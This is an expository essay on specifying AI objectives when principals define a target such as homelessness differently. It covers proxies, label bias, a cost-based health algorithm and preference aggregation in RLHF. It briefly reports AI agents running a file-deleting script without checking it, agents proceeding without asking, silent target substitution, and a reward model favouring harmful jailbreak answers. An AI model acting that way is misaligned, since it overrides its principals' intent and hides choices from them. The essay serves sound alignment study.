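# Specifying an AI system's objective when its principals define the target differently

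## Operational definitions, principals and AI objectives

An AI system that acts for people works from a statement of what they want, which may be a quantity its developers want raised or lowered or an instruction its users type. The system then looks for actions that fit that statement well. The people who direct a system often describe the result they want in the same words, such as "less homelessness", but disagree about what counts as homelessness. The system still needs a definite objective, so it ends up using somebody's definition, sometimes without anyone having discussed the choice. Statistical agencies are familiar with this problem because governments ask them for figures on things that different offices define differently.

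When a family loses its home and moves in with relatives, the help it can get may depend on how each agency defines homelessness. Central Florida Public Media's *The issues that arise when federal agencies define child homelessness differently* (2023) describes such families in Macon, Georgia. The school district considers children in these "doubled-up" families homeless and offers them tutoring, uniforms and transport, but federal law does not let it help with housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) runs the programme that pays rent, for up to six months, but its definition does not count these families as homeless.

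School districts identified 1,548,191 homeless children and young people in the 2023–24 school year, according to the National Center for Homeless Education's *Education of Children and Youth Experiencing Homelessness in the United States* (2026), and 1,150,630 of them, about three quarters, lived doubled up. HUD counted 745,652 homeless people of all ages in January 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?* (2026). Subtracting one total from the other would mean little because one covers a school year and the other a single night. HUD's counts also exclude families who live with others because of economic hardship, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, has pointed out.

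### From a word to an objective

A commuter asks a navigation app for a good route home. The target is the outcome that people want a system to bring about or predict, before anyone has said how to measure it. Here it is a good route home. An operational definition is a rule precise enough to decide, case by case, what counts as an instance of the target, such as "the route that gets the driver to the front door soonest". The app cannot observe an arrival that has not happened yet, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as driving time predicted from the speed of other phones on the road. The objective is whatever the system in fact optimizes, which for this app is the predicted driving time. The commuter is a principal, a person or body on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions or interests it should serve. Residents of the side street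 that now fills with cars are stakeholders, people the system affects whether or not they can give it any input.

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics, where Percy Bridgman argued in the 1920s that a concept such as length means no more than the operations by which people measure it. Few people now hold so strict a view, but many still define terms by how to measure them. One example is England's rule for its annual count of rough sleepers, given in full in the Government Statistical Service's February 2019 feasibility report, *Harmonisation of definitions of homelessness for United Kingdom (UK) official statistics*. The rule covers people who are asleep, bedded down or about to bed down in the open air, and people in places not designed for habitation, such as stairwells, barns and cars. It defines "about to bed down" as sitting on or in one's bedding, or standing next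 to it, so a volunteer can decide on the spot whether to count someone standing beside a sleeping bag.

Getting from a loose idea to a rule like that takes several choices. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) lay these out in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, using a framework from the social sciences. They start with a "background concept", all the meanings that people attach to a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition, the "systematized concept". They then build instruments and apply them to get measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Somebody has to pick the groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, say), then the linguistic patterns to look for, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then a way to combine the counts. Choosing who does the counting comes later, and sociolinguists, members of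 the groups and cheaper crowdworkers would each bring something different to the task.

Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about the concept from arguments about the instrument, partly because many more people can take part in arguments about the concept. A policymaker or a member of an affected community may have firm views on what counts as demeaning but none on how to train a classifier. Despite its name, an operational definition belongs mostly to the argument about the concept. It settles, for example, whether a person asleep in a parked car counts as a rough sleeper. Whether the volunteers looked in every car park is a question about measurement.

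People use proxies when the thing they have defined is hard to observe. HUD's definition of homelessness includes people who are staying with friends and cannot stay longer than 14 days, but USAFacts notes that its dataset leaves them out, so the published total is a proxy even for HUD's own definition. Predictive policing, an example in LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), is a more damaging case. The stated target is less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the model on past arrests. Arrests track where police have been at least as much as where crime has occurred. The model sends more officers to neighbourhoods with many past arrests, the officers make more arrests there, and the new data appear to confirm the prediction. The model cannot correct this because it has no access to the target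 apart from the proxy.

It is also not obvious who the principals are. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), a paper on the design of AI agents, has designers identify which stakeholders the system should benefit most and, separately, who its users are. A caseworker who types queries into a city's housing system is a user, while the principal may be the housing department. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) contrasts a wide definition of stakeholders from management theory, which includes everyone who can affect an organization's purpose or be affected by it, with a narrow one limited to those without whose support the organization would not exist. Here, a stakeholder is anyone the system affects, which is close to the wide definition. LaCroix instead calls developers, companies, regulators and users "shareholders" and allows affected people to be principals too, depending on context. People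 sleeping outside are stakeholders in a homelessness programme, but whether they should also be principals is a political question.

### Bad proxies, definitional uncertainty and definitional conflict

When an AI system disappoints the people it works for, they tend to say "that isn't what we meant", whatever went wrong. Three different faults can lead to this complaint, and they need different fixes.

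Sometimes the principals agree on the target, but the proxy measures it badly. For example, a commuter and a navigation app's designers agree that the best route is the one that reaches the front door soonest, but predicted driving time leaves out twenty minutes of looking for parking. Better measurement fixes this, and everyone can tell when it has because they share a standard for checking the new proxy. Predictive policing is also an example, as long as all the parties mean the same thing by "crime".

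Definitional uncertainty arises when one definition governs but the system does not know which. The app may be unsure whether "good" means quickest or cheapest to a driver travelling alone, but it can ask, and the driver knows or can at least decide. Sometimes the law has already settled the definition. The Government Statistical Service's 2019 report records that a household in England, Scotland or Wales counted as threatened with homelessness if it was likely to lose its home within 56 days, while in Northern Ireland the limit was 28. A system handling an application from Belfast under those rules might not know which limit to apply. Much formal work on AI objectives deals with this kind of uncertainty. In an assistance game, a mathematical model that LaCroix discusses, a person and an AI system cooperate while the system infers the person's preferences from limited signals. The model assumes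 that the person has preferences to infer.

Definitional conflict occurs when several principals hold different definitions and no fact already settles which one governs. If two people share a car and only the one paying the tolls uses "good route" to mean the cheapest, a navigation app can learn exactly what each person means and still have no basis for choosing a route. If a school district and a housing agency commissioned one system together, each could cite a clear definition backed by federal authority, but neither definition would cover the joint project. A developer who acted on one definition without telling the principals that others were possible would be making a silent resolution.

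Whether a system faces definitional uncertainty or definitional conflict changes what its probabilities mean. Suppose it assigns 70 per cent to definition A and 30 per cent to definition B. Under definitional uncertainty, these are beliefs about a fact, and one question to the right person can settle it. In a definitional conflict there is no such fact, so the percentages could only be the weights given to each principal's view, and somebody would have to justify them. A system that treats a conflict as uncertainty will keep collecting evidence about a question that evidence cannot answer, or side with whoever supplied the most data.

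A conflict between principals is easy to mistake for a bad proxy. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) compares AI tools for deliberation that use different measures of success. Depolarization tools try to move people's answers on a rating scale towards the middle. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, drafts statements that a whole group can endorse, and other tools aim to improve each person's moral reasoning. The paper treats these measures as different proxies for deliberative success, each defensible in some contexts. But if two funders of one tool disagreed about whether people should end up nearer the middle, refining the rating scale would not resolve their disagreement. A rough test for a conflict is whether the principals would still score the outcome differently if everything could be measured perfectly.

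The dispute over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is similar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychometric profile, the efficiency of learning new skills, or a system's place on a ladder of capabilities. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a sixth position rejected the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, so another reader might draw the boundaries elsewhere, but the main point does not depend on those details. The paper remarks that three prominent definitions describe three different quantities, rather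 than giving three estimates of the same one. More test results would make the measurement of each quantity more precise, but would not determine which one should define AGI.

Some cases fit neither description, because the principal has not yet made up their mind. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that in certain tasks the target only becomes definite as people react to drafts and options. In their example, a person starts out thinking that quality and cost matter equally, sees that cost hardly varies among the available options, and then gives more weight to quality. If asked for a definition at the outset, that person would have given one they later revised.

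Principals who share a definition can still disagree about priorities. Two councillors may both accept every detail of the rough-sleeper rule, including what it says about bedding, but one may want the largest fall in the city-wide count while the other wants the money spent in a particular district, or on families first. Rewriting the definition will not resolve this disagreement. Conversely, the same action may suit principals with different definitions, in which case their conflict has no practical effect for the time being.

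### What statistical agencies do, and where the comparison is weak

Statistical agencies can respond to rival definitions through harmonization, which means bringing separate measures to a common definition before or after collecting the data. GAO's *Homelessness* recommended that the relevant federal departments develop a common vocabulary, and in May 2014 HUD released data standards developed with the departments for health and for veterans. UK statisticians sought a single definition of homelessness but concluded in 2019 that it was not possible in the short term, because the four nations' laws and record systems differed too much. They also use the term "harmonization" more loosely, and the Government Statistical Service's *GSS harmonisation support* applies it even to telling users which sources they cannot compare.

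A crosswalk is a table or formula that converts figures produced under one definition into estimates under another, without changing either definition. If surveys showed that half of the households likely to lose their homes within 56 days would do so within 28, a statistician could double a 28-day count to estimate the 56-day count, assuming the same ratio holds wherever the count comes from. The UK report mentions such adjustments only as something to consider in the longer term, once someone has worked out the cost.

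Reported divergence means publishing results under each definition and explaining why they differ. The UK moved towards this approach after failing to find a single definition of homelessness. *Improving the clarity, comparability and transparency of UK homelessness statistics*, a case study from the UK Statistics Authority, describes the 2019 report as a first step towards openness about what users can compare. In September 2019, the Government Statistical Service released an interactive tool that shows how each country collects its figures and what happens to a person who seeks help with housing there.

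All of this applies to AI only in part. A statistical agency can publish three totals side by side and let readers use whichever suits their purpose. An AI system that spends a budget has to choose an action, and the money it puts into one programme is not available for the others. Its actions also change what it later measures, as with the arrest data. Official figures lead to action too, and the National Center for Homeless Education says that its kind of data helps guide funding decisions. But a person reads those figures, perhaps with the footnotes, before any money is spent, whereas an AI system with authority to spend may act without anyone reading them first.

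### One budget, three definitions

In an invented example, a city asks an AI system to spend one budget on "reducing homelessness". At the start, 100 people sleep outside, 400 are in temporary accommodation and 500 are about to lose their homes. These groups resemble categories in the UK's official statistics, and each person belongs to exactly one group. The city's principals hold three definitions of homelessness. Definition 1 includes only the people sleeping outside (100 at the start), definition 2 adds those in temporary accommodation (500 in total), and definition 3 also adds those about to lose their homes (1,000 in total).

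The budget will pay for any one of four programmes. Suppose the counts are exact and the system knows what each programme would achieve, which rules out bad proxies and guesswork. The table shows how much each programme would reduce the number of homeless people under each definition.

| Programme | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Definition 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Street outreach | 40 | 0 | 0 |
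| Rehousing | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Prevention | 0 | 10 | 140 |
| Mixed | 20 | 35 | 50 |

The rows are calculated from the changes in each group. If the number sleeping outside falls by *a*, the number in temporary accommodation by *b* and the number about to lose their homes by *c*, the reductions under the three definitions are *a*, *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + *c*. Street outreach moves 40 people from the street into temporary accommodation, so *a* is 40, *b* is −40, and there is no reduction under a definition that covers both groups. Rehousing lowers the number on the street by 10 and the number in temporary accommodation by 50. Prevention doesn't change the number on the street, but it lowers the number in temporary accommodation by 10 and the number about to lose their homes by 130. The mixed programme lowers the three groups by 20, 15 and 15.

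Street outreach is the best programme under definition 1, with a reduction of 40. Rehousing is best under definition 2, with a reduction of 60, and prevention is best under definition 3, with a reduction of 140.

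## How a definition becomes a training target, and where disagreement is lost

The city in the example knew exactly what each of its four programmes would achieve. In practice, an AI system has to learn this from records of past cases or from people's ratings. Developers and others make several choices in turning the word "homelessness" into a quantity the system learns to predict, and any of these choices can replace one definition with another.

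### From concept to loss function

Suppose the city wants a model to show caseworkers which households most need help keeping their homes. Developers would train it on past cases, each with a label, the recorded answer the model should learn to reproduce. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes the path from an ideal definition to recorded data as a chain of operationalizations. The table follows such a chain for the city's model, adding the concept at the start and the loss function at the end. The loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

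| Step | In the city's model | Who typically decides |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Homelessness | Managers at the city or at the developer |
| Idealized variable | Whether a household would become homeless within a year if it got no help | Caseworkers and developers, if anyone writes it down |
| Intended label | Whether the household did become homeless within the year | Developers |
| Recorded label | Whether the city's database of temporary accommodation shows the household moving in | Designers of the database and the staff who fill it in |
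| Loss function | The penalty for each gap between prediction and label | Engineers, often by using a standard formula |

The recorded label matches none of the city's three definitions. Someone who sleeps outside and never enters temporary accommodation gets the same label as someone in a secure flat. The designers of the database may have chosen the label years before anyone thought of training a model on it.

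Managers seem to make most of the choices at the top of the table. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. None of the ten had worked out a system's objective with its intended users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said the objective came from their own management or business strategy department, or from a client's management, and they often found the process unclear. Only three used outside stakeholders to check whether an objective was worth pursuing.

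The survey results are similar. Practitioners mostly involved outsiders in testing prototypes (42 per cent) or usability (41 per cent), when developers have usually already settled the objective. While 32 per cent said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11 per cent had involved such people. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is across the industry, and 99 of the survey's participants came from Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. But the interviewees had volunteered, and nearly all described trying to push for outside stakeholders' interests, so they were probably no less concerned about those interests than other practitioners.

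An objective set by those in charge may be only a phrase, such as "find the households in most need", which somebody then has to make precise. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning practitioners have difficulty with this step.

### Accurate labels for the wrong variable

Tal uses a pneumonia case to show how a model can go wrong even when its labels are correct. In 1995 Rich Caruana worked on a neural network to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Trained on records of which patients had died, it predicted deaths well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time. But a second algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors' explanation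 was that they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate. A hospital that followed the model would have given these patients a lower priority for admission.

The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died under the care patients actually received. Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the variable decision makers have in mind and the label developers intend to collect.

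Two more familiar faults occur later in the chain. If a clerk had entered some deaths as discharges, that would have been a data acquisition error. If the hospital's records had missed patients who died at home, the actual labels would have differed from the intended ones, which Tal calls label bias. Cleaner records would fix both faults, but they would not have helped Caruana, because they would still have shown good results for asthmatic patients, who received extra care. Target specification bias is also broader than the use of a bad proxy, such as cost for illness, because it can occur even when the label and the target are the same kind of thing, in this case deaths.

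Tal takes a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can build a clock around. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each of the world's best clocks departs from the definition and include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly state what they are holding equal between patients, investigate how real care differed from those conditions, and report accuracy relative to the ideal variable.

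This works for the second, the unit of time, because metrologists have agreed on its definition. In health care, Tal notes, patients, physicians, administrators, insurers and policymakers may define the same target in conflicting ways, and he recommends consulting widely about what a prediction is for. Until these people agree, the size of the bias depends on whose definition is used as the standard. A manager forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under the hospital's usual care needs exactly the variable that Caruana's labels recorded, so the low predicted risk for asthmatic patients is correct for that purpose.

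Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give a more general account of proxies using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram, Y*, stands for the target, which nobody can observe. Another, Y, stands for the proxy in the data. The paper names five biases that can separate what developers want to predict from what their data record:

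- **Outcome measurement error** is a systematic difference between target and proxy. The city's database has this fault because it misses people who sleep outside.
- **Intervention effects** arise when past decisions changed the outcome. A household that kept its home because a caseworker helped it looks as though it was never at risk.
- **Selective labels** are outcomes that appear only for the option someone chose. Nobody can look up what would have happened to that household without help.
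- **Selection bias** arises when past decisions depended on people's characteristics. If caseworkers usually helped families first, the records contain few families who went without help.
- **Confounding** arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a worrying telephone call that the caseworker never wrote down.

Outcome measurement error can affect any model, but the other biases matter only when decisions informed by the model can change the outcome, as they do in most public services.

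Guerdan and colleagues divide a developer's work into a measurement model, which is the set of assumptions linking the proxy to the target, and a prediction model, which learns to predict the proxy. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but they cannot test the measurement model this way because the data do not include Y*. Every predictive model for decision support contains a measurement model, though developers often leave it unstated. The paper lists five published methods that combine human and machine decisions and assume the proxy equals the target.

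One way to expose such an assumption is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. A model that perfectly predicted who would enter temporary accommodation would still miss people in doorways. The diagram has only one Y*, but in a definitional conflict each principal would need a separate one, and the same proxy could suit some principals much better than others. The city's database would cover 400 of the 500 people in definition 2, those in temporary accommodation, but none of the people in definition 1.

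Sosa and Betancourt prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) that more data of the same kind will not make up for a missing variable. Two cities could have identical records of temporary accommodation while 100 people sleep outside in one and 1,000 in the other. Any method that uses only these records must behave the same way in both cities, so no number of records or amount of computing power will let it settle near 100 in one and near 1,000 in the other. Telling the cities apart requires new information, such as a street count, or a further assumption.

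Sosa and Betancourt also point out that neither the data nor the algorithm determines the target. Someone has to translate a question into a quantity, and an AI system that produces polished answers may do this before anyone has thought about it. They use the term "target substitution" for replacing a difficult question with one that is easier to compute. For example, an AI system asked whether a treatment reduces mortality may fit a predictive model and report the treatment's coefficient, which need not be the treatment's effect. A system asked who should receive the treatment may name the patients at highest risk, although others might benefit more. An AI agent that does this without telling its principals has made a silent resolution. Sosa and Betancourt give these cases as illustrations and do not measure how often current systems behave this way.

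### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems rely on commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

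The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Estimating benefit directly would mean working out what difference the programme makes to each patient, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The manufacturer then used total medical spending in the coming year as the label for need, so cost had replaced benefit as the target before training began.

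The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, competing demands from work and child care, and distrust of the health system. They simulated an algorithm without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

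Even a perfect forecast of spending would have this fault, as the Oracle Test would show. To see how much depended on the label alone, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
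|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of the three models was reasonably good at identifying the patients the other two were trained to find, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning that the share of Black patients in the selected group differed almost twofold between models. Doctors' judgement did little to correct this. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random within each band of risk scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

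The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a new label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

If the target is need, cost is a bad proxy, and Obermeyer and colleagues mostly treat it as one. But they also say that predicting cost was reasonable, because the programme existed partly to reduce costs, and that one could justify any of the three labels as a guide to who would benefit. A finance director who wants lower spending and a clinician who wants to treat the sickest would choose different patients even with perfect data on cost and health. A combined label does not settle that disagreement, because whoever builds it must decide how much weight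 to give health relative to cost.

### Fitting one score to raters who disagree

In the health-care case, one party chose one label for everyone. When labels come from human raters, each rater may apply a different definition, and the training procedure combines them.

Suppose the city asks raters how many fewer homeless people each programme would leave, and it trains a model to give each programme a single score. A common loss function is squared error, which squares the gap between the score and each rater's answer and adds up the results. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ be the shares of raters who hold each definition, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ their answers for one programme. Training looks for the score *s* that minimizes

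*w*₁(*s* − *x*₁)² + *w*₂(*s* − *x*₂)² + *w*₃(*s* − *x*₃)².

The slope of this expression is zero when *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃, which is the weighted average of the answers. With equal shares of raters, outreach scores 13.3, rehousing 43.3, prevention 50 and the mixed programme 35. Rehousing would reduce homelessness by 10 under definition 1 and by 60 under the others, so its score of 43.3 is not correct under any of them. Prevention scores highest largely because definition 3 covers the most people and so produces the largest number, 140.

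Chatbot developers more often ask raters to pick the better of two responses, since people find this easier than spelling out what makes a response good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers one response to another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent.

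*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's definition is hidden context if nobody records it. The paper proves that when choices depend on hidden context, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it.

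The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Training adjusts an option's reward until its predicted win rate against a randomly drawn opponent equals its actual win rate in the raters' choices. Against the same set of opponents, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Options with higher actual win rates therefore get higher rewards, and the actual win rate is the Borda count on a different scale. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, random pairs and a model that can give any option any reward. Real reward models have limited data and must generalize to new responses, so the result holds only approximately for them.

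For the city's four programmes, each rater in effect gives 3 points to the best programme under their definition, then 2, 1 and 0.

| Programme | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Definition 3 | Total, one rater per definition | Average, if 70% hold definition 1 and 15% each of the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Street outreach | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Rehousing | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.45 |
| Prevention | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
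| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.85 |

When equal shares of raters hold each definition, rehousing wins. Training with squared error on the same raters' numerical answers put prevention first, so an engineer's choice of training method can change which programme the city funds. When 70 per cent of raters hold definition 1, outreach wins, as it also would under squared error. Only the mix of raters differs between the two pools, so that mix determined the definition, and whoever recruited the raters may not have known that they held different ones.

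The outcome can also be one that no rater wanted most. If the raters who do not hold definition 1 split evenly between the other two, rehousing wins when less than 50 per cent of all raters hold definition 1. Outreach wins when more than 60 per cent do. In between, the mixed programme wins, although it is not the best under any definition and most raters would put outreach first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example of a majority's first choice losing, in which three people out of five like blue best but red wins by 7 points to 6.

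The list of options can also change which one wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that AI-generated responses often include many near-copies of one answer, and that the number of copies can change the scores of the others. Suppose 65 per cent of the city's raters hold definition 1, which makes outreach the winner. If somebody lists prevention twice with slightly different wording, the mixed programme overtakes outreach, by 2.65 points to 2.60. Each extra copy of prevention helps the mixed programme more than outreach, because the mixed programme beats prevention in 82.5 per cent of comparisons and outreach beats it in only 65 per cent.

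Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model and discard the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the city, outreach would then win once more than 50 per cent of raters used definition 1, whereas the threshold was 60 per cent without the majority vote.

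Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes justified. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters' departures from the average are random and have the same distribution for every option, pairwise training ranks the options as the average would. Different definitions produce systematic departures instead. Raters who hold definition 1 will favour outreach and mark down prevention every time, and collecting more ratings from them only makes this pattern clearer.

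Pairwise choices also lose information about how much better one option is than another. A rater who holds definition 3 gives prevention 140 and rehousing 60, but the comparison records only that prevention won. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which spares most users a small inconvenience but deprives a minority of information they badly need. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs another case, in which the option with the highest total value loses because it never comes first on any single query. Averages, however, give more influence to whoever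 reports the largest numbers, as definition 3 did under squared error.

Later work explicitly treats the training formula as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches common training objectives to the voting rules they resemble and notes that changing who is in the pool does not by itself remove a rule's faults. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces loss functions that correspond to other voting rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately. They still have to decide how preferences should be aggregated, which no loss function can determine.

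Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to expose the hidden disagreement. They used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. They trained a reward model on both halves without labelling which criterion applied to each comparison, then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings.

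Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. In one version, the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness ratings and 77 per cent when it was trained only on harmlessness ratings, but 53 per cent when it was trained on both. The method detected the conflict without any information that there were two criteria. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

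A wide range shows that raters disagree about a response, but not which definitions they hold or whose should count. Using the low end also favours whichever raters like a response least, which is a choice about whose view matters. With a record of the criterion behind each rating, developers could train separate models and combine them openly. This dataset had such a record because its creators gave separate instructions for the two halves. When raters interpret the same instruction differently, no such record exists unless someone asks them what they took it to mean.

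## Detecting an unclear target and asking about it

Developers can ask raters how they interpreted an instruction, and a deployed AI system can ask its principals what they meant by one. Suppose a city manager tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases and email, to choose a programme that reduces homelessness. The agent can ask what the manager means by homelessness before it commits the budget, or it can pick a meaning itself and proceed. In recent experiments, agents usually proceeded without asking.

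### Ask, assume or proceed

The agent first has to notice that the request has more than one reading, then work out whether the readings lead to different actions. If the budget could pay only for outreach or rehousing, definitions 2 and 3 would both favour rehousing, so asking the manager to choose between those definitions would waste time. With all four programmes on offer, each definition favours a different one, so the manager's answer affects which programme to fund.

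The agent can clear up some doubts without asking anyone, for example by checking whether the council resolution that created the budget defines homelessness. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *JUST DO IT!?*, gave agents a folder containing two scripts and told them to run the one that organizes files. The agents often guessed from the file names instead of reading both scripts first, and ran one that deleted everything.

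If the doubt remains, the agent can ask and wait for a reply. It can also state an assumption, such as counting people in temporary accommodation as homeless, and carry on. Or it can proceed without comment, which is harmless if every reading leads to the same action, but otherwise means the agent has chosen a reading without telling its principals.

A stated assumption is more useful if the manager reads it before the agent spends the money, because the manager can still correct it. That is almost as good as answering a question. If the manager first sees the assumption in the final report, they learn which definition the agent used but can no longer change the programme.

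### What an answer is worth

According to decision theory, an agent should ask when the value of information is greater than the drawbacks of asking, including the delay and the use of the manager's time. The value of information is how much better the expected result is when the agent decides with the answer than without it.

To apply the rule to the city, assume for now that the problem is definitional uncertainty. One of the three definitions governs the budget and the manager knows which, but the agent considers each equally likely. Broader definitions produce larger numbers, so the table shows each programme's result as a fraction of the best result available under the same definition.

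| Programme | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Definition 3 | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Street outreach | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Rehousing | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Prevention | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that definition *i* applies and *u*(*a*, *i*) the score of programme *a* under it. Without asking, the agent does best to choose the programme with the highest expected score, *p*₁*u*(*a*, 1) + *p*₂*u*(*a*, 2) + *p*₃*u*(*a*, 3), which is rehousing at 0.56. If the manager names the definition, the agent can choose the best programme for it and score 1.00 every time. Asking can therefore raise the expected score by up to 0.44.

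If waiting for the manager reduced what the programme achieved by a tenth, asking would have an expected score of 0.90, still far above 0.56. But if the agent were already 90 per cent sure of definition 2 and gave the other two 5 per cent each, rehousing would have an expected score of 0.93, and asking would be the worse choice given the same delay.

The rule also covers stated assumptions. If the manager has probability *q* of reading the assumption in time and correcting it when it is wrong, choosing rehousing and saying why has an expected score of 0.56 + 0.44*q*, or 0.78 at *q* = 0.5. A stated assumption may be the better choice when reading a note takes the manager less time than answering a question and the money will not go out for a week.

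Questions that reveal equal amounts of information can have different values. Suppose the agent asks only whether people in temporary accommodation count. If the answer is "no", definition 1 is correct, and the agent would choose outreach and score 1.00. If the answer is "yes", definitions 2 and 3 remain, and the agent would choose rehousing, which averages 0.71 across them. The expected score is 0.81, so the question is worth 0.25. If the agent asked instead whether people about to lose their homes count, the expected score would be 0.75, and the question would be worth 0.19. Each question separates one definition from the other two, and all three are equally likely, so both questions reveal the same amount of information by a standard measure.

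*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which an agent must choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but could not affect the choice.

These calculations depend on two inputs that the agent has to supply, one of which is the scale. If the agent counted people instead of dividing by the best result, its choice without asking would be prevention, with an expected reduction of 50 people. A perfect answer would raise the expected reduction to 80. Asking is worthwhile on both scales, but the agent's default programme changes.

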